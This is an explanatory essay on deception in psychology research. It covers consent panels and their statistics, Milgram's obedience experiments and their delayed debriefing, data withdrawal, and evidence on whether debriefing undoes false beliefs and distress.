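Suppose the psychologist describes her study to a panel of 60 students and none of them objects. She can't conclude that nobody would. If 2% of all students would object, the chance that 60 students picked at random include no objector is 0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 30%. If 5% would object, the chance falls to 4.6%. By the usual statistical convention, she can rule out a rate if it would give a result this favourable less than 5% of the time. So the highest rate *p* that she can't rule out with a panel of *n* people is the one for which

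(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small rates the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 60 people, it gives 5%. If somebody on the panel does object, the same principle leads to a different formula.

| Panel result | Share who object | Highest rate the panel can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 of 25 | 4% | 18% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 5% |
| 4 of 100 | 4% | 9% |
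| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1% |

Sally's class, with one objector in 25, would pass Athabasca's 5% limit at face value, and so would a panel with four in 100. But the true rate could be as high as 18% in the first case and 9% in the second. To show that the rate is below 5% despite four objections, the psychologist would need a panel of about 180. A board that adopts a limit should therefore also decide whether she must show that the rate is below it, or may proceed unless the panel shows that the rate is above it. The first rule is better for participants, and since she is the one who wants to deceive them, it seems fair that she should find the extra people.

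These figures allow only for chance, because they assume that the panel is a random sample of the students who might take part. A panel of psychology students who enjoy experiments would make objections seem less common than they are, however large the panel was.

If four in 100 students really would object, the psychologist should expect about four objectors among her 100 participants, and there is a 98% chance of at least one. It is therefore hard to read the newer British rule as prohibiting any deception that somebody is likely to object to, because almost every large study would fail and a researcher could improve her chances of approval just by recruiting fewer people. Reading "typically" literally makes the rule too permissive. A typical participant is one of the majority, so a deception that infuriated 40 in every 100 students would pass.

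Athabasca's 5% lies between these extremes, but it counts all refusals to take part, including those from people who dislike puzzles or have no free hour. The psychologist can allow for this by giving a second panel the same description without the deception. If 12 in 100 refuse the full version and 10 in 100 refuse the second, the deception probably accounts for only about two of the refusals, and with panels of this size even that difference could be chance. Mannucci's two questions also help, because a student can decline to take part herself and still vote to let the study go ahead.

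No single percentage can be right for every deception, because some objections are much more serious than others. A board could reasonably allow a study that would mildly irritate one student in ten, but not one that would seriously distress one in a hundred. It should therefore ask panel members how strongly they object and why, and set a lower limit for worse reactions. Panels are least informative about rare reactions, however. Even if none of 300 students objects, the true rate could still be 1%, so for serious harm the board has to rely mainly on keeping the study mild.

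### The participant who would have refused

Um objects that if a participant would have refused, it is no answer to tell her that most people would not mind. Better statistics do not resolve this objection. He accepts that researchers can't mention everything. If a participant hates pink and would have stayed away had she known that the laboratory walls were pink, a researcher who never thought to mention the walls has not been dishonest. A researcher who deliberately deceives her on the grounds that no reasonable person would care is different, because that researcher knew exactly what she didn't know and could have asked her.

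A perfect forecast of participants' objections would not satisfy Um either. He points out that others can violate a person's rights even if her self-respect is so low that she believes she has none. Similarly, a participant who does not object to a deception may still have been wronged by it.

The best reply is to treat the panel's answer as a forecast rather than as the participant's own answer. The board uses the forecast to decide which studies to allow, knowing that it will be wrong about a few people whom the board can't identify in advance. If one possible objector were enough to stop a study, boards could approve almost no deception. Um doesn't go that far, since he accepts that valuable research may sometimes justify deception. The board then uses the forecast to keep the number of objectors small and their grievances minor, and the value of the research has to justify the grievances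 that remain. Dana may still have a complaint. The psychologist can't answer it by quoting the panel, but she can explain herself and offer to remove Dana's data.

This defends the board's decision, but Dana still had no choice. Agreeing to deception beforehand would give her some choice, and Um proposes two ways to make that agreement more specific. Researchers can list the possibilities without revealing which is true, as when they tell patients that a pill may be a drug or a sugar pill. Or they can name the subject on which they may mislead people and promise honesty about everything else. Um compares this to poker, where players accept bluffing about the cards but not an extra card up a sleeve. Both methods work better for pills than for false scores, because a student who has read that her score may be random, or that the researchers may mislead her about her performance, will probably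 dismiss a bad result. Um acknowledges that his methods would spoil some studies.

Clarke proposes telling someone other than the participant about the deception. Like Um, he worries that a panel of peers may fail to anticipate the preferences of unusual people, and he thinks that having similar tastes isn't enough to let one person consent for another. Suppose instead that the psychologist tells everything to an aunt who knows Dana well. The aunt advises Dana that the study will do her no harm, and Dana decides for herself whether to trust the advice. Clarke calls this "indirect consent" and compares it to buying a new food because a reliable regulator has approved it, without understanding the ingredients. It differs from ordinary proxy consent, in which the aunt would make the decision.

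Few participants can bring a suitable relative to advise them, so Clarke suggests that an institution could give advice by type of person, such as saying that a study suits most people but not those with certain personalities. This would help people whom a panel overlooks, provided that they recognise themselves in the description. It could also reveal the deception. If Dana read that the study was unsuitable for students who take bad marks hard, she would know what to expect. The psychologist could avoid this by sending all applicants a long questionnaire some weeks earlier, with a question about bad marks among many others, and inviting only those who would not be badly upset. Her results would then apply only to fairly resilient students, who may be the least likely to give up on a puzzle after a low score.

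## How do deceived participants react when they are told?

Most people don't seem to mind much when they learn that a psychologist has deceived them. In the best-known survey of deceived participants, Stanley Milgram questioned the people from his obedience experiments in 1962. More than four in five said they were glad to have taken part, even though they had been through far worse than a false test score. Milgram later cited their answers in his defence. Researchers who have since studied his papers at Yale University found that most of these people had learned the truth only months later, from a report that came with the questionnaire.

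### The obedience experiments

About 780 people from New Haven and Bridgeport, Connecticut, took part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. They believed they were helping with a study of whether punishment improves learning. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the version that became the standard procedure. Each participant drew lots with an actor posing as another volunteer. The draw was rigged so that the participant always became the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". A second actor, playing the experimenter, strapped the learner into a chair and took the teacher to the next room.

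The teacher tested the learner's memory and had to punish each wrong answer by pressing the next of 30 switches on a shock generator. The switches went up to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner received no shocks, and his cries were recordings. He complained about his heart at 150 volts, screamed from 300 and fell silent after 345. Whenever the teacher hesitated to go on, the experimenter urged him to continue. The last of his prompts was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

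In this version, 65% of the teachers gave the highest shock. The rate was the same in the first published experiment. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 participants gave the highest shock and 14 stopped earlier. Milgram wrote that the strain reduced some participants to "twitching, stuttering" wrecks.

In July 1962 Milgram mailed the participants a report on the study and a questionnaire. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43% of those who answered were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. People who had obeyed gave much the same answers as people who had refused. The Open University gives a combined figure of 84% for those who were glad or very glad. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all afterwards.

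Milgram sent out about 800 questionnaires, and PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* describes a later analysis of 656 completed ones, so at least 82% of the participants must have replied. If 84% of those 656 people were glad to have taken part, then nearly seven in ten of all participants were, even if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy. The number of unhappy participants is less certain. Only eight or nine of the 656 would have been sorry, but up to 144 others didn't reply.

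### What Milgram told them, and when

Gina Perry, an Australian journalist who spent four years on the Yale archive, found that about 600 of Milgram's participants, roughly three quarters, went home believing that they had shocked a man. Most of them did not get the full story until the July mailing. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments in introductory social psychology* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) summarises her findings. Scholars had believed for decades that everybody left the laboratory knowing the shocks were fake, because Milgram's 1963 article, in a section headed "Interview and dehoax", described a friendly reconciliation between teacher and learner and an effort to reduce any tension.

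Instead of telling these people the truth, Russell reports, Milgram had the experimenter say that the labels on the generator were meant for mice and small rats, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed to be. Milgram worried that if he admitted the truth, word would spread through New Haven and spoil the later sessions. Sometimes the experimenter skipped even this explanation. One participant later searched the newspaper's death notices for the learner. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, quotes another from the archive who had nightmares that night because he feared he had killed the man in the chair.

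Participants in the last few versions of the experiment learned the truth at the end of their session and received the questionnaire a month or two later. The earliest participants had been misled twice and received it almost a year after their session. Averaging the two groups' answers combines reactions to very different treatment.

Few students learn about this. Milgram's widely shown documentary, *Obedience*, includes only participants who received an honest explanation. Griggs and Whitehead checked the introductory social psychology textbooks then in use, some of them dated 2015, and found that none covered the recent criticisms.

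The mailing probably influenced the answers too. In the report, Milgram explained the deception and why it had been necessary, and participants read this before saying how they felt about the experiment. Any who had worried for months about the learner also found out that they had hurt nobody, so some of the gladness must have been relief.

Some of the participants' approval also came from a sense of having helped. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, studied the participants' reactions in the archive and concluded that their happiness needs more explaining than their lack of distress. They think participants were happy because the experimenter had convinced them that they were contributing to a progressive cause. One participant quoted in The American Scholar was delighted to have been part of the project and hoped that his efforts had been useful.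 Haslam and colleagues consider this happiness more troubling than the stress, because the researchers were promoting an ideology that made it seem right to hurt somebody. If they are right, participants approved of how they had been influenced partly because of that same influence.

Other researchers think that this account relies too heavily on the questionnaires. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that participants filled them in long after the sessions and that the debriefing influenced their answers. It contrasts them with interviews recorded immediately after the experiment, from which Hollander and Turowetz concluded that people's reasons for continuing were more complicated than devotion to science. The University of Nottingham warns its students that Turowetz and Hollander questioned some of Perry's conclusions in 2018.

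There is also some doubt about how many participants Milgram deceived. He claimed that more than three quarters of them believed in the shocks, but that figure includes the 24% who had expressed some doubt. Perry puts the share who fully believed at about half. If a participant saw through the deception, his enjoyment of the experiment doesn't show that he approved of being deceived. Including such participants in the averages may also make the unhappiest people hard to find, since those who fully believed were the most likely to stop.

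### The lie and the distress

Participants who said they were glad to have taken part in Milgram's experiment were judging the whole experience, including the lie, nearly an hour of pressure and whatever they learned about themselves. The surviving complaints are often about something other than the lie. Herbert Winer, a Yale professor who took part, told Milgram that the experiment was dangerous because nobody had checked the participants' health first. Three women who spoke to a psychiatrist afterwards felt that the experimenter had railroaded them. Milgram's published script had four standard prompts, but on the recordings the experimenter urged one woman 26 times to continue.

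Milgram sketched a study that would have helped to separate distress caused by the lie from distress caused by the situation. In an undated note that Russell found in the archive, he imagined paying a fully informed volunteer $100 to receive real shocks of up to 450 volts. The teacher would then have faced the same screams without anyone lying to him about them. Milgram guessed that the results would hardly change. If the teachers had been equally upset, the lie could not have been the main source of their distress. Mannucci's readers would probably have expected that, because they objected to deceptions mainly when the situation was distressing for other reasons.

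Participants' reactions also depend on whether the truth is better or worse news than the lie. Dana, who saw a false low score, gets good news from the debriefing, because she learns that the score gave her no reason to think she reasons badly. The students who saw false high scores lose a reason to think they reason well. If the psychologist asks all hundred students how they feel about the study, some of Dana's group will express relief and some of the others disappointment, but neither reaction is an opinion about lying. The psychologist should at least report the two groups separately.

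In an unpublished version of his experiment, Milgram had people bring a friend, neighbour or relative, and secretly coached the second person to play the learner. Only 15% of the teachers continued to the end. According to Russell, Milgram told one teacher that the shocks had been fake, then suggested telling the friend that the teacher had known this all along. An honest debriefing would have revealed to the friend how far the teacher had been willing to go, and Milgram proposed this further lie to prevent the distress that the truth would cause.

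It is hard to judge from this evidence whether the experiments did lasting harm. At Yale's insistence, Milgram hired a psychiatrist, Paul Errera, to see some of the participants. In *Framing "Deception" and "Covertness" in Research*, Yanow and Schwartz-Shea (2018) quote his conclusion that none of the 32 people he interviewed showed signs of harm and most claimed to have enjoyed taking part. But Brannigan notes that 120 people had been invited, and those who were most upset may not have wanted to return to Yale.

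Some of the people Perry traced for her interviews were still troubled half a century later, but she could find only a few, and they may have agreed to talk because the experience had stayed with them. Her interviews are good evidence that lasting distress occurred, but not of how common it was. The questionnaires suggest that it affected a minority.

### Milder deceptions

Few review boards would approve Milgram's procedure today, so reactions to smaller lies are a better guide to how participants respond to the studies that boards do approve. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, cite Smith and Richardson (1983) as evidence that participants particularly enjoy deceptive studies and feel they learn more from them. Greenspan and Loftus also ran two experiments with university students.

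In the first study, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft and then took a memory test. For about three quarters of them, the questions included false details, such as a red jacket on a woman who had worn grey. A research assistant told these students about the deception when they finished. The rest received no false details. On a five-point scale, the deceived students rated their experience at 4.0 on average and the others at 3.8. Most of the difference came from how much they thought they had learned, which the deceived students rated at 3.6 and the others at 3.1. The two groups enjoyed the study about equally.

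The deceived students had received an explanation as well as a lie, and they were probably rating the explanation. The second experiment, with 439 students, supports this. The researchers misled half of them and gave each student no debriefing, a standard one, or a longer one about how memory errors arise. Average ratings rose from 3.7 without a debriefing to 4.0 with the standard one and 4.2 with the longer one. All three averages include students who had seen no false details, so people evidently like to hear what a study was about, whether or not it deceived them.

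*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports a larger American experiment, with 896 people, in which debriefing improved attitudes to the study. Participants received either no debriefing, a standard one, or one with fact-checks and links to sources. Those who received either kind of debriefing thought the study more transparent and felt less manipulated than those who were told nothing. This is evidence against the worry that telling people about a deception will make them resentful, at least when the deception involves false news stories.

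These findings are encouraging for researchers who tell small lies, but the lies concerned matters few participants cared about. Greenspan and Loftus acknowledge that their video was neither very emotional nor personally important. None of the students had been led to believe for half an hour that they were bad at reasoning, so the findings may not apply to deception that personal.

The researchers also asked whether people had enjoyed themselves, learned something or would recommend the study to a friend. These questions are no substitute for the objection test, because a student could answer yes to all of them and still think, without being asked about it, that the researcher should not have lied.

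### Annoyance and distrust

Winer was "boiling with anger" for days after his session. He confronted Milgram in his office, heard the real explanation and came to admire him. Yet Brannigan reports that when Perry interviewed Winer nearly 50 years later, he still would not forgive Milgram for putting him through the experiment. If a researcher had surveyed Winer in the first week, he would have reported anger, but a year later he might have reported admiration without mentioning the grievance he still held.

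A participant who bears no grudge can still trust researchers less than she used to, which is sensible now that she knows they sometimes lie. This distrust can start during the debriefing itself. The man who searched the death notices had already been told that the learner was not badly hurt, but by people he no longer trusted. Greenspan and Loftus cite a 1976 article by Holmes on how participants may suspect that the debriefing is a set-up for another deception. Dana's psychologist could reduce this suspicion by showing her the program that picks the scores.

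Experimental economists effectively ban lying to participants because of this risk. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, explains that one researcher's lie can spoil another's results, because people who expect deception behave differently. In Asch's conformity experiments, for example, participants who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. Collins is mainly concerned with studies of how people work with AI, where researchers often write the supposed AI's answers themselves. Many participants in these studies do online experiments all day, and he asks what happens to them after they learn in repeated debriefings that they were fooled. He says he doesn't know, and he has no data on it.

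Suspicion can be useful. Greenspan and Loftus mention an earlier study in which people who had been deceived in an experiment and then debriefed were less likely to believe other fake news stories. In the experiment with 896 people, though, the standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in true news. A general warning that some of what people read is false may make them doubt true stories too. Both results concern trust in news, and the effect on trust in scientists could be different.

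### Withdrawing data

Participants' actions after a debriefing could reveal more than their answers on a rating scale. The clearest action they can take is to withdraw their data, and very few do. In Greenspan and Loftus's first experiment, nine of the 389 students who completed both sessions (2.3%) withdrew their consent after debriefing. In the second, five of 448 (1.1%) did so after the final debriefing.

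Dana can withdraw only while the psychologist can still tell which record is hers. The psychologist could extend that time without keeping names by giving each student a slip with their record number. Dana could then write in a week later and quote the number.

Data is even harder to withdraw after publication. By then Dana's time is part of an average in a printed article, and other researchers may have copies of the data. The psychologist can delete the record from her own files and leave it out of future analyses, but she can't recall the copies. A participant who learns the truth late may have little left to withdraw. Milgram submitted his first article in December 1961, seven months before he mailed the truth to the participants it described.

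Researchers also have reason to dislike withdrawals, because the people who leave are unlikely to be typical. If Milgram had offered to delete participants' results, the 26 who gave the highest shock would have had more reason to accept than the 14 who refused to go that far. If half of the 26 had withdrawn, the obedience rate would have dropped from 65% to 48%, and the study would have reported that most participants disobeyed.

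A few withdrawals can also distort the result. Suppose 45 of the 50 students with low scores work on the puzzle for an average of 10 minutes, while the other five are so discouraged that they stop after two. The group's average is 9.2 minutes. If the students with high scores average 11 minutes, the false score has reduced effort by 1.8 minutes. Now suppose the five discouraged students, who are also the most upset, withdraw their data. The difference shrinks to one minute, so the withdrawal of 5% of the participants has removed almost half of the measured effect. The psychologist can't use the withdrawn times to correct the result, but she can report how many students withdrew from each group so that readers know to be careful.

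Withdrawal distorts satisfaction ratings in the same way. Greenspan and Loftus removed the nine students before calculating how much participants had liked the first experiment. If all nine had been in the deceived group and had given the lowest possible rating, including them would have lowered that group's average from 4.0 to about 3.9 and halved its lead over the other students. The true effect was probably smaller, but whenever the people who withdraw are the ones who minded being deceived, leaving them out makes deception look more acceptable.

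### Why so few people withdraw

Participants who disapprove of a study may still not withdraw their data, because withdrawing takes some effort, if only a question or an email, and gains them very little. A person who refuses beforehand avoids an hour that may be unpleasant, but a person who withdraws afterwards has already been through it. If the record has no name on it, deleting it barely improves her privacy. A withdrawal rate of 1% or 2% therefore does not mean that 98% or 99% approved, and it should not be compared with Athabasca University's 5% limit, which concerns people who say beforehand that they would refuse.

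Politeness also keeps people from withdrawing their data. The researcher has just apologised, explained why the work matters and thanked them for their help, so asking for the results to be thrown away feels like an insult. Students may also worry about annoying a department that marks their work, even if the consent form promises that they won't be penalised.

Many people don't mind having been deceived, especially about something as minor as the colour of a jacket. Others care a great deal but still let the researchers use their data. A participant who is angry about the lie may want the study to succeed, because otherwise she went through it for nothing. Someone with no objection to the deception may still withdraw her data because she is embarrassed by how she did.

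Unhappy participants can also leave without withdrawing anything. Of the 529 students who completed the first session of Greenspan and Loftus's second experiment, 81 did not complete the second session. Most of them probably forgot or were busy. But two thirds of the students had received some form of debriefing by then, and any who resented the researchers could have ignored the next email. Goodwill was equally hard to see in the students' behavior. Those who received the longest debriefing gave the highest ratings, but only slightly more of them left an address to hear about the results (20%, compared with 17% of those who received no debriefing), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

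The way researchers offer to withdraw data also matters. UC Irvine's template has the researcher ask every participant for permission to keep their data, so everyone has to answer. If participants must write to an office to have their data removed, the researcher treats everyone who does nothing as having agreed. Milgram's participants had even less encouragement to complain. Before they began, the experimenter had them sign a form releasing Yale from legal claims. Russell quotes the instructions, which told the experimenter to present the form with the payment receipt as a standard clearance. Psychologists who want to know whether people object would do better to ask them directly and let them answer anonymously.

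A Dutch field experiment on phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords, shows that withdrawal can offer little in some studies. The researchers sent a fake email to 10,929 employees of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, who did not know they were in an experiment (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019, *Informing, simulating experience, or both*). Among those who had received no earlier warning or practice email, about a third clicked the link and 22% gave away their password.

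Half of the employees had already received a first fake email. The researchers told them the same day that it was an imitation, but not that it belonged to an experiment or that anything would follow. Forty days later, the researchers tried to fool these employees again. The practice cut the share who gave away a password by eight percentage points, but it depended on a debriefing that was true and left out the information that would have made people wary.

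To protect the staff, Baillon and colleagues informed the ministry's employee council beforehand, did not record any passwords and analysed the data without names. They also sent everyone a long explanation with contact details the day after the last fake email. They do not list an offer to delete data among the safeguards, and it would have done little for staff because the file held no names or passwords. Staff would also have needed some courage to complain about a test that their own employer had approved.

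The option to withdraw gives participants control over their data and over whether their behaviour counts towards a result they may not want to support. But by then it is too late to refuse to take part, and withdrawing can't undo what happened during the study. A Milgram participant who pressed the last switch would still have known he had done so, even if he had been able to remove his results.

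## Does debriefing remove the effects of a deception?

Debriefing usually removes part of a deception's effect and sometimes nearly all of it, but some participants keep a false belief or a bad mood even after they accept that researchers deceived them. Donald Sharpe and Cathy Faye's survey of more than two hundred researchers who had published in 2006 or 2007 suggested that psychologists neglect debriefing, and The Psychologist reported that there was little research on which kinds work.

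In 1976 the psychologist David Holmes separated dehoaxing, which corrects the false belief, from desensitizing, which relieves any distress the study caused participants, including distress about their own behavior. One can succeed without the other. Milgram's obedient participants eventually learned that they had hurt nobody, but they still knew that they had been willing to give someone what they believed were painful shocks.

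### Why false beliefs survive

The perseverance effect is the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it has been withdrawn. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) demonstrated it with a procedure much like Dana's. The researchers gave 60 female high school students, and later 144 female undergraduates, an unfamiliar task of telling things apart. They told each student that she had succeeded or failed, then explained thoroughly that they had fixed the result at random beforehand. The invented results still influenced how the students rated their own ability.

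In the second experiment, other students watched the session and overheard the debriefing. They too went on judging the first group by the invented results. Hurt pride can't explain this, because the observers had no scores of their own.

Some students received what Ross and colleagues called a "process" debriefing, in which the researcher admitted that the result was random and also discussed how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it is discredited. This generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves. Some of them may have just learned what the researcher expected and adjusted their ratings, but the ordinary "outcome" debriefing had also made clear that the results meant nothing.

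The proposed mechanism is that people who receive a result look for its causes. Dana sees a score in the bottom fifth and remembers that she guessed two answers and once failed a maths exam. The debriefing tells her the score was false, but she still has these memories, which are accurate. They seem like independent evidence that she reasons badly, although she looked for them only because of the score. If the computer had given her a high score, she might have remembered winning a debate.

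*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) examined whether explaining a belief helps it survive debriefing. Participants read two case studies suggesting either that firefighters who take risks do better at their job or that they do worse. Some then wrote an explanation of the link, and the researchers revealed that the cases were fictitious. The beliefs persisted, and the results suggested that devising an explanation was part of the reason. Either link is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter may reach people sooner and a cautious one may avoid a fatal mistake. Neither explanation depends on the cases, so both remain just as plausible after the debriefing.

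Cathy McFarland and colleagues revised the standard debriefing in 2007. Their participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social perceptiveness, and received false feedback. Miketta and Friese (2024) explain in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* that participants given the standard debriefing learned only that the feedback was false, while those given the revised one also learned that the test was not real and measured nothing. The revised debriefing removed more of the feedback's effect. Someone who hears only that her score was random can still believe that the test measures something important and that she found it hard.

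Dana's psychologist can't use this method because her reasoning test is genuine. She could show Dana the real score instead, which would be good news. But some students who saw a false low score also did badly on the test. If she tells them only that the score they saw was random, they may assume they did well and leave with a new false belief. Showing them their real scores will upset them. She could offer the real score to anyone who wants it.

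These experiments suggest that Dana's false belief may last longer than the half hour the imaginary review board expected when it approved the study. The psychologist could reduce that risk by explaining to each student, during the debriefing, how the score may go on affecting her opinion of herself. But a procedure called "process debriefing" may not include this explanation. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* uses the term for a debriefing in which the researcher gently asks about suspicions and reveals the deception gradually. Its three goals are that participants know about every deception, understand why research sometimes needs it, and leave with a better understanding and a good opinion of psychology.

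### Debriefing after political misinformation

Modern studies of misinformation expose people to false claims that they may have strong feelings about. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether the debriefings that most American universities require can undo the effects of this exposure. In 2022 they repeated two earlier misinformation studies, one about COVID-19 and the other about elections, with 1,827 people online. One group saw misinformation, answered questions about their beliefs and then received a standard debriefing. A second group also saw misinformation but received the debriefing before the questions. A control group saw only unrelated content.

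In the COVID-19 study, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher in the first group than in the control group. In the second group, which had already heard that the material was false, it was still 8.4 points higher. The estimated benefit of the debriefing is therefore 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated with different people, was 3.6 points. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, and this one was 1.6 times its standard error. The table shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, calculated from the published standard errors.

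| Comparison | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, before debriefing, against control | 14.3 points | 7.2 to 21.4 |
| Misinformation, after debriefing, against control | 8.4 points | 2.7 to 14.1 |
| Reduction from debriefing | 5.9 points | −1.2 to 13.0 |

Going by the last row, the debriefing may have removed nearly the whole effect or none of it, and the best single guess is about two fifths. The range in the second row excludes zero, so some of the misinformation's effect almost certainly remained. A review board can conclude that this debriefing did not return participants to where they started, but it can't tell how much the debriefing helped them. If the true reduction is 5.9 points, Clayton and colleagues would have needed roughly three times as many people to have a good chance of detecting it.

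The election study was less informative because the misinformation had no clear effect on participants as a whole, so there was little for a debriefing to remove. Among Republicans, who already trusted elections less, the debriefing failed on several measures.

Clayton and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on 1,739 people with nonpolitical myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. The standard debriefing worked more consistently for these myths. People rarely have strong opinions about such trivia, so they have little reason to defend the myth. A researcher who tests a debriefing on trivia could therefore be too confident about using it after a false claim about vaccines.

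The researchers next tried to improve the debriefing. Moving it to immediately after the main questions helped Democrats but made no reliable difference overall. They then combined the early timing with two other changes. Participants read a full fact-check of the claim they had seen, and they had to click a button to affirm that they knew they had been exposed to false information for the purpose of the research. A second sentence in the affirmation corrected that specific claim.

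In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this debriefing improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. This improvement is an effect size of 1.25, which is very large for a few paragraphs of text.

Some of the improvement may be superficial. A person who has just had to affirm that a claim is false will probably not endorse it a moment later, even if she privately still believes it. Most participants finished these surveys within minutes, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the improvement was sincere or lasting. They also tested the changes to the debriefing together, so they can't say which mattered.

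Researchers who make people affirm a correction have more reason to make sure it is right. One of the sentences participants had to affirm was that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. Experts still disagree about how the pandemic began, and a participant who had followed the dispute might have clicked the button just to finish the survey.

### Naming the false detail

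Several days after the debriefing, Greenspan and Loftus also tested what their students remembered of the theft video. The misleading questions had suggested that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief took a camera, when he had taken a wallet. In the first experiment, 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still chose it five days after the debriefing, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera still chose the camera.

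In the second experiment, the longer debriefing about memory errors also named one of the two false details, the stolen camera, but not the other, the jacket. The table shows how many of the students who had accepted each detail still endorsed it about eight days later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Standard debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
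| Camera (named only in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The longer debriefing gave students the same explanation of memory errors whether they had been wrong about the jacket, the camera or both, and that explanation did almost nothing to correct mistakes about the jacket. General advice about memory evidently doesn't help someone who doesn't know which of her memories is wrong. Naming the camera may not be enough on its own either. Greenspan and Loftus never tested a standard debriefing that also named the camera, and earlier studies that named the false detail had mixed results.

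Naming the camera also made students who had never been fooled more confident in their answer. Their confidence rose from 3.4 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, presumably because they now had a reason to trust what they remembered.

This failure of the standard debriefing differs from the one Ross and colleagues found. Their students knew exactly which result was false and kept the belief anyway. A student who hears only that some of the questions were misleading has no way to tell that the jacket was grey. A better debriefing can easily supply that fact, but the perseverance effect can survive a full correction.

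*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*, the experiment with 896 Americans, supports the same conclusion. Only the debriefing with fact-checks and links to sources significantly reduced belief in the false news. The standard debriefing improved people's opinion of the study but left their false beliefs largely intact. A researcher who asks participants whether they felt well treated can therefore get a reassuring answer from people who are still misinformed.

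### False memories of childhood

Researchers can persuade people that they remember whole events that never happened, and these beliefs are surprisingly easy to remove. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (*Unringing the bell*, 2024) studied 123 people in Ireland whose relatives, usually their mothers, had supplied true stories from their childhood. The researchers added an invented story in which the participant got lost in a shopping centre at age five, using real details such as siblings' names and a favourite shop. They then interviewed each participant twice and encouraged them to recall more.

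By the end of the second interview, 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it. The interviewer then revealed that one of the stories was false, let the participant guess which, and slowly explained who had invented it and why. Immediately afterwards, 7% still believed the story and 11% still reported the memory. Of the 101 people who answered a follow-up three days later, 8% believed it and 6% reported remembering it. A lead researcher who had not interviewed the participants sent the follow-up so that participants would feel less pressure to please the interviewer.

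Some participants kept the false memory but stopped believing it. Throughout his life, the psychologist Jean Piaget could picture a man trying to kidnap him as a small child, even after he learned as an adult that his nanny had made the story up. Greene and colleagues find such cases reassuring because people act more on what they believe happened than on images they know to be false. Dana's equivalent would be to remember the low score vividly but no longer draw any conclusion from it.

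One participant who still believed they had been lost in the shopping centre said that "it's the type of thing that would have happened". This is close to the mechanism that Ross and colleagues proposed, since the story had become plausible even without the mother's word. But some participants may really have got lost as children, and their mothers may have forgotten. Two people who still both remembered and believed the event after three days seemed to be thinking of a different occasion.

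Everyone in this study received the same debriefing, so the study does not show whether a shorter one would have worked as well. The debriefing they received had several advantages over those in Clayton and colleagues' first experiments. The interviewer spoke to each person directly, identified the exact falsehood and could say where it came from. The participants also had no political reason to keep believing that they had once been lost.

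Greenspan and Loftus cite an earlier study with less encouraging results. Nearly 40% of the primary school children in it still strongly endorsed a false memory, of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO, after the researchers debriefed them. Children may find it harder than adults to reject a story that a grown-up told them was true.

### Relieving distress

Dana's main problem may be how the score made her feel. In *Debriefed but still troubled?*, Miketta and Friese (2019) studied "ego threat", which in their experiments was unflattering false feedback about qualities such as intelligence or likeability. This work is part of Miketta's doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018). Across the thesis's five studies, people who received negative feedback felt worse than those who received positive feedback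 or none, and were quicker to see hostility in others. Debriefing did not undo the harm, and some after-effects lasted a day or longer. Even an extensive personal debriefing did not fully restore people's well-being.

These experiments are the closest to Dana's, and they count against the board's assumption that she will recover when the session ends. A bad mood for a day is still a minor harm, and many real exam results cause worse. But if the risk is that small, the board should approve the study for that reason, not because it expects debriefing to remove the harm.

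Miketta and Friese's 2024 article tested McFarland's revised debriefing after a social rejection. In two experiments, with 85 and 92 students, each student played an online game of catch with two supposed people, both controlled by a computer. Half of the students received a fair share of the throws. The rest received one throw from each player at the beginning, and then the players threw only to each other, for about four minutes. The debriefing explained that the other players and their universities did not exist and that the computer had followed a script. Every student had to confirm that they fully understood this and that nobody had actually excluded them.

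The excluded students still felt worse than the others after the debriefing. Across the two experiments, the gap in negative mood was 0.77 standard deviations before the debriefing and 0.67 after it, and the gap in positive mood stayed at 0.65. The samples were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but the debriefing clearly did not close the gap. In the second experiment, 52 students answered a follow-up, half of them within about 11 hours and some after several days. The excluded students reported thinking about the game more than the others did and feeling worse about it.

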